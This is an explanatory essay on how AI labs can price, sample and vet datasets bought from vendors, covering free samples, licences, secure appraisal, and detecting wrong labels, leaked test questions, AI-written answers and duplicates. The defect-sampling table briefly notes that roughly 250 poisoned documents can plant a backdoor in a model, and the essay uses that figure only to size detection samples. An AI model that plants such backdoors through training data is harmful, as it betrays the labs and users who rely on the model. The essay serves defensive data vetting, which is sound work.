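The loss looks smaller if the buyer values precision differently. In *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing*, Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2025) define the value of data by what the buyer has to decide and how much the buyer already knows. For a standard statistical model that includes this example, their measure equals the information gain, so every halving of the variance is equally valuable.

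| Free items | Variance that remains | Share of the total reduction in variance | Share of the total information gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 33 | 67% | 24% |
| 5 | 17 | 84% | 39% |
| 10 | 9 | 92% | 52% |
| 50 | 2 | 99% | 85% |
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

By either measure, 10 items contain far more than a tenth of the value, because each item is very informative compared with what the buyer knew at the start. If each measurement had a variance of 10,000 instead, the first 10 items would provide only 18% of the total reduction in variance.

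A small part of a training dataset may be useless on its own. *Selling Data To a Machine Learner* gives the example of a classifier that reaches only 30% accuracy after training on 5% of the data. A company that can't use such a classifier would value it at zero. The company would therefore pay as much for the other 95% of the data as for the whole dataset, so the vendor would lose nothing by giving away the first 5%.

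Many datasets for post-training probably fall in between. In Toloka's test, 1,540 tasks raised a model's scores on three benchmarks, which suggests that a sample of that size can be valuable in itself. A lab can also combine samples. If ten vendors of similar data each give away a tenth of a dataset, the lab gets the equivalent of a whole dataset without paying anyone.

### When a free sample raises revenue

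In *Providing Data Samples for Free*, Drakopoulos and Makhdoumi (2023) studied when a seller should give away part of its data before selling the rest. In their model, neither the seller nor the buyer knows the true state of the world, such as how strongly customers respond to a price change, and the data help the buyer estimate it.

If the buyer only wants a more precise estimate, free samples lower the seller's revenue. In the lawyers example, the buyer can work out in advance that 10 items will reduce the variance to 9, whatever those items turn out to be. Seeing them doesn't make the other 90 seem any more valuable, so the seller loses most of its revenue.

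A free sample can raise the seller's revenue if the buyer needs the data for a decision, such as what price to charge, and its initial estimate is wrong. A company confident in a wrong estimate may offer very little for the data because it thinks they won't change its decision. A sample can show the company that it has more to learn. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) explains that without such a mistake, the seller in its model does best to sell the whole dataset at once.

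Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, give the example of a manager who has to decide whether to update a firewall and is 90% sure of the right choice. If the right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, the manager would pay at most 10 to learn which choice is right, because there is only a 10% chance that the answer would change the decision. The seller of the information thinks that each choice is equally likely to be right.

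The seller first offers a free test. If the manager's preferred choice is wrong, the test always casts doubt on it. If that choice is right, the test casts doubt on it one time in nine and otherwise proves it right. A manager who gets the doubtful result thinks the two choices are equally likely to be right, and would now pay 50 for the truth. The seller puts the chance of this result at five in nine, so it expects to earn about 28 instead of 10.

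The manager puts the chance at only one in five. If that is right, the seller's average revenue is 10, the same as without the test, so the seller gains only if the manager is overconfident. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez show more generally that selling in stages adds nothing when the two sides have the same beliefs.

Banning free samples can also be good for buyers. The manager in the example eventually learns the truth with or without the free test, but would pay only 10 if the seller could make just one offer.

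Labs may be overconfident about their own models. Suppose a lab is almost sure its model can already handle insurance contracts. A vendor could send it 50 questions about them, and if the model gets half wrong, the lab may decide it needs the other 10,000. The 50 questions have little value as training data, so the vendor risks little by giving them away. This may be one reason some vendors publish very small samples.

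A seller can also release data gradually instead of giving a sample or selling everything at once. *Providing Data Samples for Free* also works out the best prices for a seller that releases data at a constant rate. The seller charges a continuing fee for a while, then offers the rest of the dataset for a single payment. A vendor of training data could similarly start with a monthly subscription.

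### When neither side knows how useful the data are

In *Selling Data To a Machine Learner*, neither side knows this at first, but both can find out more by testing part of the data:

1. The seller gives the lab part of the dataset.
2. The lab trains its model on that part, and both sides see how accurate the model becomes. The seller doesn't need to see the model itself, only its answers to a set of test questions.
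3. Both sides use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of how good the data are.
4. The seller names a price for the rest, and the lab accepts or refuses.

The lab will pay at most the value of the model it expects to get from the whole dataset, minus the value of the model it already has from the free part. The seller doesn't know how much this particular lab values accuracy, only how common each kind of lab is.

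The main theorem concerns labs whose value for a model can be written as

*u*(*r*, *b*) = *f*(*b*) × *h*(*r*)

where *r* is the model's accuracy and *b* is the type of lab. For example, each lab might pay a fixed amount per percentage point of accuracy, with some labs paying more than others. In this case, the seller does best to sell everything at once and give nothing away.

The proof starts with an imaginary sample that provides the same information as a real one but is otherwise worth nothing to the lab. Suppose half of labs will pay 1 per point and half will pay 3, and that the dataset is equally likely to add 10 points or 2. Without a sample, labs expect 6 points. The seller's best price is then 18, which half of labs will pay, so it earns 9 on average. If the imaginary sample showed that the dataset adds 10 points, the seller would charge 30 and earn 15 on average. If it showed 2 points,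 the seller would charge 6 and earn 3. These two results are equally likely, so the seller still earns 9 on average.

The two averages are equal because the best price per point is 3 whatever the sample shows, so a good result raises revenue as much as a bad one lowers it. A real sample also gives the lab something of value. If the sample adds 2 points when the data are good and none when they are bad, the seller can charge only 24 for the rest of a good dataset, and the seller's average revenue falls to 7.5.

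The same result holds if the lab's value is the sum of the two terms instead of their product, as long as training on the sample always gives accuracy above zero.

Sharing a sample can raise the seller's revenue when labs react differently to what it reveals about quality. Suppose a start-up would pay 10 for the dataset whether it is good or bad, while a medical company would pay 100 if it is good and 10 if it is bad. The two kinds of buyer are equally common, and so are good and bad datasets. Without a sample, the seller does best to charge 55, which only the medical company will pay, and earns 27.5 on average. If a sample revealed the quality, the seller would charge 100 for a good dataset and earn 50 on average, since only the medical company would buy it. It would charge 10 for a bad one and earn 10, since both kinds of buyer would pay that. Its average revenue across good and bad datasets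 would be 30.

The sample is useful here because the seller learns from it which customers to aim for. But it raises revenue by only 2.5, so the seller should provide it only if it would lose less than that from buyers using the free items. According to *Selling Data To a Machine Learner*, this is likely when accuracy improves with more data and a model with low accuracy is worth very little compared with one with high accuracy. In a simulated example, revenue rises and falls unevenly as the sample grows, so a slightly larger sample can be better or worse for the seller.

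If parts of the dataset differ from one another, the seller also has to decide which to share. Finding the best choice, or even one reliably close to it, is computationally intractable in general. Selling everything at once is a reasonable alternative when there are few types of buyer. With *k* types, it guarantees at least 1/*k* of the highest possible revenue, or at least half with two types.

The theorem is about the average revenue of a seller that doesn't know whether its data are good. A seller that knows its data are good may still want to share a sample. In the example with prices per point, such a seller would earn 12 on average by sharing a sample and 9 by sharing none.

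### Letting the lab test without giving the data away

The simplest way for a vendor to limit the loss is to keep the sample small. According to Dawex's *What is the data sample for?*, the marketplace automatically draws samples of 5% of a dataset, up to 100 lines for spreadsheets. This protects a seller of training data well, since 100 lines are rarely enough to train on, but it does little for someone who sells measurements. In the example with the lawyers, 5% of the dataset provides 84% of the total reduction in variance.

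A vendor can also restrict what the lab does with the sample. Arrow observed that the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep their property rights in the use of information after revealing it. An evaluation-only licence is meant to preserve those rights by letting the lab test a sample but not train a final model on it. The lab can read every item, look for copied test questions and train trial models, so it can check for more kinds of defect than under any other arrangement described here. It still has to buy the sample before using it in a final model.

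NVIDIA (2026) provides sample video, image and audio files under a licence of this kind. Users may copy and modify the files only to evaluate NVIDIA's technologies, and may not pass them on. When the licence ends, they must destroy all copies and anything derived from them, and confirm this in writing if NVIDIA asks. The licence is for people trying out NVIDIA's products, not for labs deciding whether to buy data, but a data vendor could adopt similar terms. The vendor would have to settle whether a model trained on the files counts as derived from them, which NVIDIA's licence leaves open.

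A paid licence gives the buyer much broader rights. The vendor Defined.ai's standard *Data License Agreement* (2022) lets customers train models on its data and sell those models. It also disclaims any warranty that the data are accurate or will achieve a particular result, so customers have good reason to test the data before paying.

An evaluation-only licence is weak because the vendor can hardly check whether the lab obeys it. A lab could train on the sample anyway, or study how the vendor designs its tasks and have its own contractors write similar ones. Arrow wrote that using information productively "is bound to reveal it, at least in part". A licence also does little to protect a seller of measurements, since a buyer that has deleted the files will still know the average.

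A sandbox lets a lab test data without receiving the files. *Try Before You Buy* (2020), by Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris, proposes that marketplaces run a buyer's algorithm on each dataset and report how well it performs. Testing every combination of 20 datasets would take more than a million runs, but testing each one separately takes 20. In their experiments, buyers with only these separate results chose almost as well as buyers who knew how every combination would perform.

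A sandbox of this kind tests whether the data help the lab's model, which is what the lab cares about most. But the lab can't read the items, so it may not find out why a dataset performs well or badly. A high score, for example, could come from leaked test questions. Both sides also have to trust the sandbox's operator, who has access to the lab's algorithm and the vendor's data.

### Appraisal by secure computation

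Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. In secure multi-party computation, two parties calculate something from their combined data without showing each other the data. One common method splits every number into random-looking shares. For example, a computer might hide the number 7 by giving one party 52 and the other 55. The shares add up to 107, and dropping the hundreds leaves 7. Neither share reveals anything by itself, but the parties can do arithmetic on their shares and combine only the final results.

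Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, used this technique to appraise training data. Training a model this way would be very slow, so they used a shortcut. The lab first works out, on its own computers, how its model would have to change to make fewer errors on a test set. The lab and the vendor then jointly calculate how far the vendor's data would push the model in that direction. Both sides learn the score, or only whether it is above a threshold the lab has chosen.

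Xu and colleagues tested the method on datasets with known defects and compared its rankings with the actual benefit of training on each dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

- They swapped some of the labels for handwritten 1s and 7s in ten datasets, at rates from 10% to 100%. The correlation was 0.96.
- They varied the shares of planes and cars in image datasets, for a lab that had too few pictures of cars. The correlation was 0.92 overall, but only 0.25 among datasets in which at least 55% of the pictures were cars.
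- They removed 10 of the 30 measurements from breast cancer records. The average correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.81, and the results varied much more from one run to the next.

A simpler score, which measured how surprising the data were to the lab's model, ranked the datasets of handwritten digits in exactly the wrong order. Wrong labels are surprising too, so the worst dataset got the highest score.

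These experiments used small, simple classifiers. The method also assumes that both sides follow the rules. A dishonest vendor could submit a good dataset for appraisal and deliver a different one, and a lab that requested many appraisals might reconstruct some of the data from the scores.

*SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) guards against switched datasets by having the vendor publish a cryptographic commitment before the appraisal. The commitment works like a sealed copy of the dataset. It reveals nothing about the data, but the lab would notice if the vendor later replaced them. The method also detects whether either side departs from the agreed calculation. It works with transformers, the type of model behind chatbots. Appraising one batch of data on a large transformer takes about two hours, so 100 batches run one after another would take more than eight days.

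The two sides still need a third party, such as a marketplace, that follows the rules and doesn't collude with either of them. A commitment guarantees only that the lab appraises the same data it buys. A vendor can still commit to bad data that happen to score well, but the method makes this harder to do on purpose by keeping the lab's model and test questions secret from the vendor.

### What a refusal means when honest sellers have something to lose

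How strongly a refusal suggests bad data depends on the terms of the request as well as its size. Suppose half of 100 vendors have good data. A lab asks each of them for 10,000 items with no restrictions on their use, and 30 of the good vendors and 45 of the bad ones refuse. A vendor that refuses has a 40% chance of having good data, down from 50% before the request, so the lab has learned very little.

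Now suppose the lab asks for 50 items under an evaluation-only licence. The good vendors have much less to lose, so only 5 of them refuse, but the same 45 bad vendors still refuse. A vendor that refuses therefore has only a 10% chance of having good data. The lab can learn more from refusals by making requests that an honest vendor could easily accept.

How much a seller loses also depends on the kind of data. A seller of measurements has good reason to refuse to give away even five items, because those five may contain most of what the buyer wants to know, but a vendor of training tasks can't plausibly say the same about five tasks. A licensor that has promised its customers confidentiality can't send its records even under a strict licence, though it might still agree to a secure appraisal.

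A refusal reveals nothing about quality if the vendor doesn't know the quality either and simply earns most by selling everything at once.

A vendor that refuses to send files may offer a sandbox or a secure appraisal instead. This is better than a flat refusal, but it can also suit dishonest vendors. Someone selling machine-written answers as the work of experts might gladly let a computer score them, as long as nobody at the lab reads them.

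## What a random sample can and cannot detect

Honest vendors often want to keep free samples small, and a small sample may contain no defective items even when the dataset does. This section assumes that the vendor draws the sample at random from the dataset it is selling, although a lab shouldn't take this for granted. The lab will find a defect only if the sample contains a defective item and the lab recognizes it.

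### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a share *p* of the items in a dataset are defective. Each item in the sample is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so all *m* of them are sound with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The chance that the sample contains at least one defective item is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup> has to fall to 0.05, which happens when *m* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the lab needs about 3/*p* items.

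| Defective items | Chance that 15 items include one | Chance that 100 items include one | Chance that 1,000 items include one | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 4 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 4% | 33% | about 7,500 |
| 250 in 10 million | 0.04% | 0.25% | 2.5% | about 120,000 |

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, even a public sample of 15 items will probably include a wrong one. The last row gives roughly the number of poisoned documents that can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a sample of 1,000 items would almost certainly contain none of them.

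The sample size needed depends on the share of bad items and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. If 1% of items are bad, a sample of 299 is enough whether the dataset has a million items or a billion. But a fixed number of bad documents gets harder to find as the dataset grows, because they make up a smaller share of it. If 250 documents among 100,000 are bad, the lab would need to sample only about 1,200.

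The formula also shows how little a clean sample proves. A lab that finds no defects in *m* items can be 95% confident only that the defect rate is below about 3/*m*. For 15 items, the exact limit is 18%.

Most large datasets contain a few errors, so a lab usually cares more about how many there are than whether there are any. Suppose a lab would accept a dataset with 2% wrong answers but not one with 10%. If it checks 100 items and rejects the dataset when six or more are wrong, it will reject about 94% of the datasets with the higher error rate and fewer than 2% of those with the lower one. To tell 2% from 3% and keep the chance of a mistake to 5% in each direction, it would have to check about 2,600 items.

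### Whether the lab recognizes the defect

If the lab recognizes a defective item with probability *r*, then *rp* replaces *p* in the formulas, and the lab needs about 3/(*rp*) items. A reviewer who notices half of the wrong answers needs twice as large a sample as one who notices all of them.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of noticing each defective item. If the reviewer shares the mistaken belief that produced the wrong answers, they will all look right, and a larger sample won't help.

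Tests also flag some sound items. If a test flags a share *f* of them, it flags a share *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all items. When the defect is rare, most of the flagged items may be sound, so the lab has to recheck the flagged items or show that the test flags a larger share than it would in a clean dataset.

### Wrong labels

The most direct test for wrong labels is to have experts redo some of the work. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes such a check of two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. The check covered 275 items from one dataset and 100 from the other, and about 42% of the items in each contained errors. At that rate, a random sample of six items has a 96% chance of including at least one with an error. Yet researchers had routinely used both datasets to test AI models. Correcting the answers raised the models' measured accuracy by 11 to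 23 percentage points. The researchers had more than enough items to find the problem, but finding it required carefully checking individual formulas.

To save reviewers' time, the same project used AI to direct them to the items most likely to be wrong. A lab could do this with a sample, but it would also have to check some of the other items to estimate the overall error rate.

A lab can estimate *r* by planting errors of its own. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, they probably catch about 70% of similar real ones. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) uses planted errors to train an automatic detector for image datasets. The detector found real errors in several well-known datasets. It found many in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, but few in PascalVOC, an older dataset. Planted errors are a good guide only if they resemble the real ones, and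 a careless contractor may make mistakes that the lab wouldn't think to plant.

A lab can sometimes measure noise without rechecking any labels. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2019) studies data in which each item has *d* measurements and a label that is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. Learning the weights takes a number of items proportional to *d*, but estimating the noise can take a number proportional to only √*d*. With 10,000 measurements per item, this could mean hundreds of items instead of tens of thousands.

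The method compares pairs of items. If the labels depend on the measurements, items with similar measurements should tend to have similar labels. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, so even a small sample provides many comparisons.

Kong and Valiant suggest that data sellers could use this method for a "verify then buy" arrangement, with a sample too small to train on but large enough to test. The arrangement would largely avoid Arrow's paradox, at least for data this simple. The sample has to be larger if the buyer doesn't know how the measurements are correlated. Like the sample variance, the method can't reveal consistent mistakes.

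### Data for the wrong task

A lab can check whether a dataset suits its task by comparing the sample with examples of what its users ask for. Suppose 30% of users' questions are about insurance but only 5% of the dataset's are. A sample of 100 items would contain about five insurance questions instead of 30, so the lab would easily notice. Checking for rarer topics requires a larger sample. If a topic makes up 1% of users' questions and none of 300 sampled items is about it, the lab can be 95% confident that the topic is less common in the dataset than in users' questions.

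This works only for differences that the lab thinks to look for and that are visible in the items. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory*, describe a difference that wasn't visible. Their AI system turned public records into 14 datasets in less than four days, at a cost of about $2.74 each. One was for predicting whether a company's first government research award would lead to a second, larger one. According to its documentation, the outcome played no part in selecting the companies, but the code left out some companies because of what happened to them later.

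An AI reviewer read the code and approved the dataset without noticing the contradiction. Other AI agents then trained models on it successfully. A separate review of 12 of the datasets found the problem by comparing the code with the documentation. No sample, however large, could have revealed it, because the excluded companies weren't in the dataset. Nobody has measured how much this affected the models, but the case shows why a lab should ask how the vendor selected its items as well as request a sample.

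### Leaked test questions

Developers usually look for leaked test questions by searching for long runs of identical text, which misses reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They used a program that represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers to find the training items closest in meaning to each test question. An AI model then judged whether each of these items posed the same problem as the test question.

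An estimated four in 10,000 training items were reworded test questions. In experiments, training models on data with that proportion of reworded questions raised their scores on other questions from the same reasoning test by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve, so the higher scores gave a misleading impression of general ability.

At four items in 10,000, a sample needs about 7,500 items to have a 95% chance of including one. How many more the lab needs depends on its test:

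- The AI judge recognized at least 96% of equivalent problems. It missed about 30% of competition problems that overlapped with a test question without being equivalent to it, and a lab looking for those would need about 10,800 items.
- The best single standard filter removed only 6.5% of the reworded competition problems that Spiesberger and colleagues had found. A lab relying on it would need about 115,000 items.

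The AI judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs in a sample that people had checked, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a second AI model recheck every pair the first one flagged.

Few vendors would give away 10,000 items for this purpose. A lab would do better to have someone search the whole dataset.

### Machine-written answers

The best AI detectors now work well on undisguised text, though the reviewers of OpenAI's contractors had instructions not to rely on them. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that one commercial detector, Pangram, could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy. Epoch AI tested three detectors on AI text and on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT existed. According to The Decoder, none missed more than 0.7% of the ordinary AI text. Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms on the human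 passages, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 (3.8%).

General-purpose models have also become better at recognizing AI-generated text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports a test on 860 documents in which models had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote the prose, and which of them supplied the ideas. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got both right for 27% of the documents, compared with 91% for current frontier models.

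AI-written text is much harder to detect when it is disguised. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors did poorly when a model imitated a particular author's style. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors missed more than 96% of AI-written research abstracts after a tool reworded them to sound human-written. Models that can judge who supplied the ideas may do better on such text, because rewording changes the prose more than the ideas.

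Suppose 10% of a vendor's answers are machine-written. If nobody has disguised them, a lab that samples about 30 answers has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If a tool has reworded them and the detector catches only 4% of them, the lab needs to sample about 750 answers for the same chance.

Even 750 items are too few if the detector raises false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 3.8% of human text would flag about 28.5 of 750 items on average if people had written them all, and about 28.7 if 10% were disguised AI text, so the lab couldn't tell the two datasets apart. A detector with no false alarms in 495 passages is better, but by the 3/*m* rule, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would produce four or five false alarms in 750 items, compared with three correct detections.

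AI use is also harder to detect in short answers. Chicago Booth reports that the commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words. A rating or a choice between two answers contains no prose to analyse. For such data, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing workers' answers with one another. Careful workers should agree more often than they would by chance, but so will workers who all copy from the same AI, and the method has to allow for this. A lab could use it only if several people had labelled the same items and the sample included their separate answers.

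### Duplicates

Small samples are particularly bad at revealing duplicates, because the lab has to draw both copies to notice one. Suppose a dataset of a million items consists of 500,000 distinct items that each appear twice. Half of the dataset is redundant, but a random sample of 1,000 items has a 61% chance of containing no duplicates.

More generally, a dataset of *N* items that each appear twice has *N*/2 pairs, and a random sample of *m* items has a chance of about (*m*/*N*)² of including both members of a given pair. The sample therefore contains about *m*²/(2*N*) pairs on average. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this average has to be about 3, which requires a sample of √(6*N*) items, or about 2,450 for a dataset of a million items and 7,750 for one of ten million. A lab that knows the size of the dataset can estimate the share of all items that have a copy by dividing the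 share of sampled items that have a copy in the sample by the fraction of the dataset it sampled. The estimate will be rough if the lab has found only one or two pairs.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in real web data. In one widely used dataset, 33% of the documents were near-duplicates. When its builders started with 20 times as many web files, the share rose to 83%.

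A training test on a random sample can make the whole dataset look better than it is. Fang and colleagues compared two ways of drawing a small sample from a larger dataset. A model trained on a simple random sample averaged 44.4 over 22 tasks. When they instead kept or dropped whole groups of duplicates together, so that the sample was as repetitive as the full dataset, the average fell to 34.1. A lab could ask the vendor to draw the sample this second way, but the vendor would first have to find the duplicates.

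Using a small model in the test makes the problem worse. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on limited pools of documents, so that some documents were repeated. The repetition barely affected the smallest models, but the harm grew quickly with model size. More capable models also responded to a text and its translation more like copies of one document, so data that is varied for a small model can be repetitive for a large one.

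Kazdan and colleagues also measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in collections of 10,000 to 100 million documents. Similarity rose predictably up to about a million documents and much faster beyond ten million. In a dataset of machine-written text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of the size, so small samples of it are especially likely to look more varied than the whole.

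### Predicting the value of the whole dataset

A lab can also train a model on the sample and use the result to predict how useful the whole dataset would be. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (Kang, Just and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method for doing this. In the paper's setting, several sellers each reveal a small "pilot" dataset, and the buyer must decide how much to buy from each. The buyer also has a validation set of examples that represent its task.

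The method has four steps:

1. The buyer trains models on different mixtures of the pilot data and measures their accuracy.
2. For each mixture, it calculates how far the training data are from the validation set. The distance is the least effort it would take to turn one collection into the other, as if each were a pile of earth that someone had to move. Labels count as part of the data, so wrong labels increase the distance.
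3. It fits a simple formula that predicts accuracy from distance, which lets it estimate the accuracy of mixtures it hasn't tried.
4. It makes these estimates for two sample sizes, *N*<sub>0</sub> and *N*<sub>1</sub>, and extends the trend to a larger size *N*.

The last step assumes that accuracy *A* rises by the same amount each time the data grow by the same factor:

*A*(*N*) = *A*(*N*<sub>1</sub>) + [*A*(*N*<sub>1</sub>) − *A*(*N*<sub>0</sub>)] × log(*N*/*N*<sub>1</sub>) / log(*N*<sub>1</sub>/*N*<sub>0</sub>)

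Suppose a model reaches 60% accuracy with 667 items and 63% with 1,000, and the forecast for 10,000 items is 80%. If chance raised the second result by one point, from a true figure of 62%, the forecast should be only 73%. The buyer therefore has to measure the pilot results very precisely.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on small photographs from three sources, all with some wrong labels. They used 1,000 pilot images per source to predict how accurate a model would be when trained on up to 10,000 images. The more flexible version of their formula was off by less than two percentage points on average. They also adapted an existing model to find objects in street scenes, which is closer to how labs use purchased data. There, forecasts from 1,000 images were off by at most 0.4 points on the standard accuracy score. In another test, they used the forecasts to choose 50,000 images from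 several sources, and the resulting model was more accurate than models trained on images selected using other methods.

These are good results, but the buyer in the photograph test saw a tenth of the final amount of data. A lab that receives 50 items from a dataset of 10,000 sees only one in 200. The method also assumes that sellers provide honest random samples and that the validation set represents the buyer's task.

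Very small samples can still be informative if the lab has experience with similar datasets. In *Data Budgeting for Machine Learning*, Zhao, Liang and Zou (2022) collected 383 tabular datasets and tried to predict the final accuracy of a model on each. They repeatedly split a small pilot sample into training and test sets and recorded how accuracy changed with the amount of training data. They compared the usual method, which extends that curve, with one that had learned from other datasets how early results relate to final ones.

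| Items in the pilot sample | Variation explained by extending the curve | Variation explained by learning from other datasets |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 17% | 51% |
| 100 | 55% | 63% |
| 200 | 75% | 76% |

Experience with other datasets made a large difference when the pilot sample had 50 items, but hardly any when it had 200. A lab that has bought many datasets and kept its pilot results can therefore learn more from a small sample than a first-time buyer can. Predictions were worse for datasets with a rare category, because a pilot sample contained few examples of it.

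### Whether small tests predict large results

Training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so labs use small models instead. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of this practice for language models. It trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text and measured how often a small model identified the better of two collections for a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better with the same amount of computing.

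How a lab trains its small models can also change how they rank datasets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight change in the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, could reverse the ranking of two datasets. Labs usually train on every dataset with the same settings to make the comparison fair, but different datasets work best with different settings. Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the correlation between the small model's ranking and that of a carefully tuned larger model to above 0.95.

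Researchers disagree about how far such results extend. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that a change in training data usually had similar effects on large models and on models up to 175 times smaller, but that models 370 times smaller predicted those effects poorly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues are more cautious in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). They had to try about 256 combinations of settings at each size before very small models followed a trend accurate enough to extrapolate. When they extrapolated much further, forecasts from different sets of runs varied widely.

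Lourie and colleagues also held the training data fixed. Among models trained on the same data, those that predict text better are generally more capable, but this no longer holds when the models are trained on different data. They conclude that small experiments can currently predict the effects of changing the data only to a limited extent, and those effects are what a lab comparing vendors wants to know. *DataDecide* suggests that this conclusion may be too pessimistic for large collections of general text. It is less clear whether its 80% figure applies to the small, specialized datasets that vendors sell for post-training.

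Better forecasts of a model's scores may still be too inaccurate to show which dataset to buy. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier results. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. But if two datasets would produce models that differ by one point, errors of two points in the forecasts could easily lead a buyer to choose the worse dataset. The buyer would lose little, because the two datasets would be nearly equally good.

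A small test can be highly accurate overall and still lead to an expensive mistake. Suppose a lab ranks 23 datasets correctly except that it swaps the best two. The rank correlation is 0.999, yet if the best dataset is far better than all the others, the lab misses most of the possible gain. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) works out the worst cases for several measures of agreement. With at least 15 options, a lab could pick the worst one even when the ordinary correlation between the small test's results and the true values is 0.9.

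These are worst cases, and Viola doesn't claim they are likely. A lab can guard against them by using the small test to choose a few promising datasets and then testing those with a larger model. But the second test would need much more data than a vendor is likely to give away, so the lab would probably have to buy that data.

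## Samples the seller picks and checks the buyer controls

The sampling formulas in the last section fail if the vendor chooses which items the lab sees. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 items and only 20% of them are good. Its 2,000 good items are enough to send 50 flawless ones to each of 40 labs without using any item twice. If a lab's 50 items were a random draw, the lab could be almost certain that much more than 20% of the dataset was good, since the chance of drawing 50 good items from this dataset is about 1 in 10<sup>35</sup>. A lab that knows the vendor picked them learns only that the dataset contains at least 50 good items, or 0.5% of the total.

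Choosing good items for a free sample is called cherry-picking. It takes little work, because the vendor has to check only about 250 items to find 50 good ones. But a vendor that doesn't know which of its answers are wrong can only pick the ones that look most polished.

Asking for a larger sample doesn't help much. The vendor in the example wouldn't have to show a bad item until the lab asked for more than 2,000, and few honest vendors would give away a fifth of a dataset. Public samples are especially easy to cherry-pick. *DaDaDa* (2026), a collection of listings from data marketplaces, records sample files that anyone can download from sellers' product pages. A seller has plenty of time to choose such a file, and nothing in the file shows how it was chosen.

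### What a picked sample can still reveal

A lab can learn more from a picked sample if it knows how many items the vendor chose from. Suppose the vendor examines 20 random items and shows the best five. If 90% of the dataset's items are sound, the vendor will almost always find five sound ones. If only 20% are sound, it will do so 37% of the time. A lab that initially thought these two cases equally likely should put the chance that the dataset is good at 73% after seeing five sound items. A single faulty item would be far stronger evidence that the dataset is bad, because a vendor with good data would almost never have to show one.

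The table compares this sample with five items drawn at random. Half of all datasets are good, and 90% of the items in a good dataset are sound. The lab accepts a random sample if at least three of the five items are sound, and a picked sample only if all five are.

| Sound items in a bad dataset | Wrong decisions with five random items | Wrong decisions with the best five of 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|
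| 20% | 3.3% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A random sample is usually better for the lab, but a sample picked by the vendor is better when bad datasets are very bad. If only 5% of a vendor's items are sound, the vendor will rarely find five sound ones among 20, so the lab benefits from the vendor's search through the other 15.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) gives general conditions under which picked evidence is more informative than random evidence. Suppose the lab scores each item instead of marking it sound or faulty, and datasets differ only in their average score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of 20 items reveal about as much about the average as 12 random items. The best items in a bell curve lie at a fairly predictable distance above the average, so the lab can estimate the average by subtracting that distance.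 If scores instead follow an exponential distribution, in which a few items are far better than the rest, the best five of 20 reveal only about as much as two or three random items, because the top scores depend too much on whether the vendor happened to find an exceptional item.

Di Tillio and colleagues prove that when the seller has more items to choose from, the buyer is better off if the items follow a bell curve and worse off if they follow an exponential distribution. With a bell curve, a single item picked from an unlimited number would reveal the average exactly.

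The lab can use these results only if it knows how many items the vendor examined. If the vendor secretly examined 200 items instead of 20, it would find at least five sound ones 97% of the time, even in a dataset where only 5% of items are sound.

A lab can limit the search by drawing the 20 items itself and letting the vendor withhold 15. This might suit a licensor that has to hold back items containing personal details. Candidates for the agrégation, a French examination for teachers, similarly draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, showed that rules limiting what a sender can choose to reveal sometimes make its disclosures more informative.

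### Whether people allow for cherry-picking

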